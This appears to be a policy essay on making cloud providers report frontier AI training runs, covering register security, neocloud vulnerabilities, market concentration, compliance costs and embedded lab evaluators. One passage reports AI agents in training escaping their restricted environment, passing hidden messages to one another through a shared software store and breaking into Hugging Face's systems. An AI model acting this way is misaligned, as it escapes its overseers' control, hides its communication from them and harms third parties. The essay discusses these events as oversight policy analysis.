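A register of frontier training runs would probably list the developer, the provider, the location, the number of chips and the dates. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to steal a company's most valuable unreleased model could use the register to learn where the model is kept and when it will be ready. Investors could also trade on the information.

Cloud companies guard much of this closely. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts for *Compute North vs. Compute South*, including three from hyperscalers, and none was willing or able to say how many AI chips the providers had in each region. Outsiders can now estimate the size of the biggest sites from satellite images, so the main new secrets in a register would be which customer is training what, where and when.

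Unlike CALEA, a reporting duty doesn't require a built-in way to copy a customer's data. Someone who stole the register would have a list, but not a copy of a model or a tool for eavesdropping on customers. The danger would grow if the government also demanded live readings from the chips, because that would require a permanent connection into the provider's systems.

Recent tests suggest that some providers would struggle to protect even a list. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests that the authors' research firm, SemiAnalysis, ran on 32 clusters from 25 AI clouds between April and July 2026. The testers used publicly known flaws, some of them public for more than three years, along with commercial and open AI models, so they posed no special threat.

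At one provider, each customer had a web page showing how its machines were performing. The page fetched its data with a key that could read every customer's records. The testers could see how busy other customers' chips were, how much data moved between the chips, and the names of some projects. The customers included banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

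At another provider, several customers shared the system that assigned jobs to machines, and its software was more than two years out of date. The testers set up a second customer account and showed that they could run programs on it from their first account. One of the real customers on the system sold public access to AI models, so an attacker could have read its users' questions and perhaps altered the answers. At a third provider, the testers could list 532 machines and connection points on a shared network, including those of other customers.

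The providers have fixed the faults that SemiAnalysis reported, or say they have. Nanos and colleagues do not say how many of the 25 providers had serious faults, and SemiAnalysis benefits from attention because it sells research on the industry. Large companies had faults too. One of the Microsoft systems they tested was running an outdated Nvidia driver.

The first case matters most for reporting because a provider would use the same data, chip use and network traffic, to recognise a training run. A duty to collect more of this data and keep it for years would give a careless provider more to leak. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring providers to store the records on systems that customers cannot reach.

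Frontier developers already distrust their cloud providers. Nanos and colleagues say that these developers rent whole machines without the provider's software and generally give the provider only limited access. This protects the developers from other customers and from the provider's mistakes, but it also leaves the provider with less evidence of what they are doing. The provider can still count the chips in the contract and measure how much electricity they use.

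### Large clouds, neoclouds and the cost of complying

The cloud market was concentrated before any reporting duty existed. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 61 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2023 and 63 percent two years later. Their share was 67 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas 2026), which uses Synergy's data.

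In late 2025 Amazon had 29 percent of the cloud market, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a year later Google had gained three points and Amazon had lost three, which would put them at about 16 and 26 percent. These figures don't fit well with a combined share of 67 percent, so Synergy may have revised its older estimates.

Those shares cover all kinds of cloud service. Ownership of AI chips is at least as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who later studies whether a reporting duty helped the hyperscalers will have to account for this trend.

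Neoclouds have still grown quickly. CoreWeave's cloud revenue rose from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $1.5 billion a quarter by the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Neoclouds and frontier labs together made up 44 percent of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales, according to Tunguz's *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026). That figure overstates their share of all AI compute, because the hyperscalers also use chips they design themselves.

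There are also many tiny providers. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips and rated 84 of them, which together accounted for about 95 percent of the market. The technology blog Interconnected argued in 2023 that a cloud rule would be easy to enforce because only a handful of clouds mattered, compared with more than 4,000 American banks. It also warned that the rule would make the biggest clouds bigger.

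Whether that warning comes true depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose that a compliance programme costs $1 million a year and that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The table shows what a provider would earn from one training run of 100 days at each threshold:

| Threshold in operations | H100s needed | Rent from the run | Compliance cost as a share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | $139 million | 0.7% |
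| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | $13.9 million | 7% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 | $1.4 million | 72% |

A provider that can host a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations can easily afford to report it. If the threshold were 10<sup>24</sup>, the reporting programme would cost most of the rent from a customer at that threshold, and a small provider might prefer to turn the customer away. A cloud regulator could exempt any provider that owns too few chips to reach the threshold. Small banks never had this kind of protection, because even a bank with a few hundred customers can receive a suspicious deposit.

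Staffing is a constraint as well as money. BizTechReports (2026) reported that 43 percent of the 50 neoclouds in a study by the research firm Omdia were looking for network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps. A duty to watch traffic and analyse chip readings would need the same kinds of specialists.

Neoclouds may soon have to identify their customers even without a government rule. According to Faisal's account of a report in The Information, Nvidia now asks them to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so the evidence is second-hand. If the report is true, a neocloud would already have done part of the work that a government rule would require.

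Nvidia could also use such lists to see which customers rent from several neoclouds and so might be splitting a workload to stay under a threshold. But a list of planned customers doesn't show who later uses the chips, and it leaves out anyone who trains on chips designed by Google or Amazon. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want the information, because it decides which neoclouds get scarce chips and has offered some neoclouds financial support.

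Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a "gatekeeper" is a company that controls an important route between businesses and their customers, which is different from what Kraakman meant by the word. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to give Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds this status, which brings duties meant to help competitors and make it easier for customers to switch providers. These duties could weaken cloud oversight by making it easier for developers to leave a provider that asks them questions.

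### Where Kraakman's conditions hold

Kraakman would enlist a third party only when the state cannot deter wrongdoers directly. Large American AI developers don't fit this condition well, since they are well known and can pay fines. California's SB 53 already regulates anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act also covers only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

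Direct penalties are much weaker against a shell company that dissolves once its model is finished, or a foreign lab that ignores American courts. In these cases, the cloud provider may be the only company a regulator can reach.

Providers also lack a strong reason of their own to look for dangerous developers. They check whether a large customer can pay, and export law now gives some of them a reason to find out who owns the customer. But they earn nothing by asking what a model will be able to do, and they lose money by turning away a paying customer, so a legal duty would change their behaviour.

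The claim that providers can reliably stop misconduct is harder to support. A report does not stop misconduct by itself, and a developer that all the large clouds refused could still use its own data centre. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that any advanced chips smuggled into China were probably in private clusters, where they would attract less attention than in a public cloud.

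The burden looks acceptable if the threshold is high and the trigger is objective. Together, the conditions support a narrow reporting duty aimed at developers that other forms of oversight cannot reach, but give little support to using cloud providers as the main way to supervise OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Overseeing developers directly

Direct oversight of the leading labs expanded in late 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams. Both commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

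Some outside evaluators already work inside the labs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it has given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

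People inside a lab can learn things that nobody could learn by counting chips. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training found ways out of their restricted environment. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents left messages for one another in a shared software store, and in July agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the attack on 13 July, about a week before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

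The owner of the chips would probably have seen only a normal training run. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal records would have had a better chance of noticing, although OpenAI's staff had the same records and took weeks to find the first signs.

Embedded evaluators depend on the developer's cooperation, because the developer chooses them, agrees what they may examine and can end the arrangement. Even bank examiners, who have legal powers, visited TD Bank for more than ten years without getting it to fix its largest monitoring gap. A cloud provider's report would give evaluators an outside figure to compare with what the developer tells them. If a developer declared that it was using 50,000 chips for training and its providers counted 200,000, the evaluators could ask about the difference.

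That check can detect only large discrepancies. At OpenAI's scale in late 2025, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use less than 1 percent of a year's research and training compute. A provider's totals would not reveal one undeclared run among so many experiments.

Cloud reports would add the most by finding developers that nobody is auditing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. A developer could train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations by renting about 0.2 percent of that for 100 days, at a cost of around $140 million. A well-funded start-up, a large company outside the AI industry or a foreign government could afford this. An auditor inside OpenAI would not hear of such a developer, but the cloud provider would know of it from the day it signed the contract.

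Nobody knows how many such developers exist, because counts of large models rely mostly on public announcements. There may be very few. A provider could therefore compare its largest customers with a public list of developers already under direct oversight, and report only those not on the list. This would keep the best-known labs' training schedules out of the register, and providers would rarely have to report on companies they own shares in.
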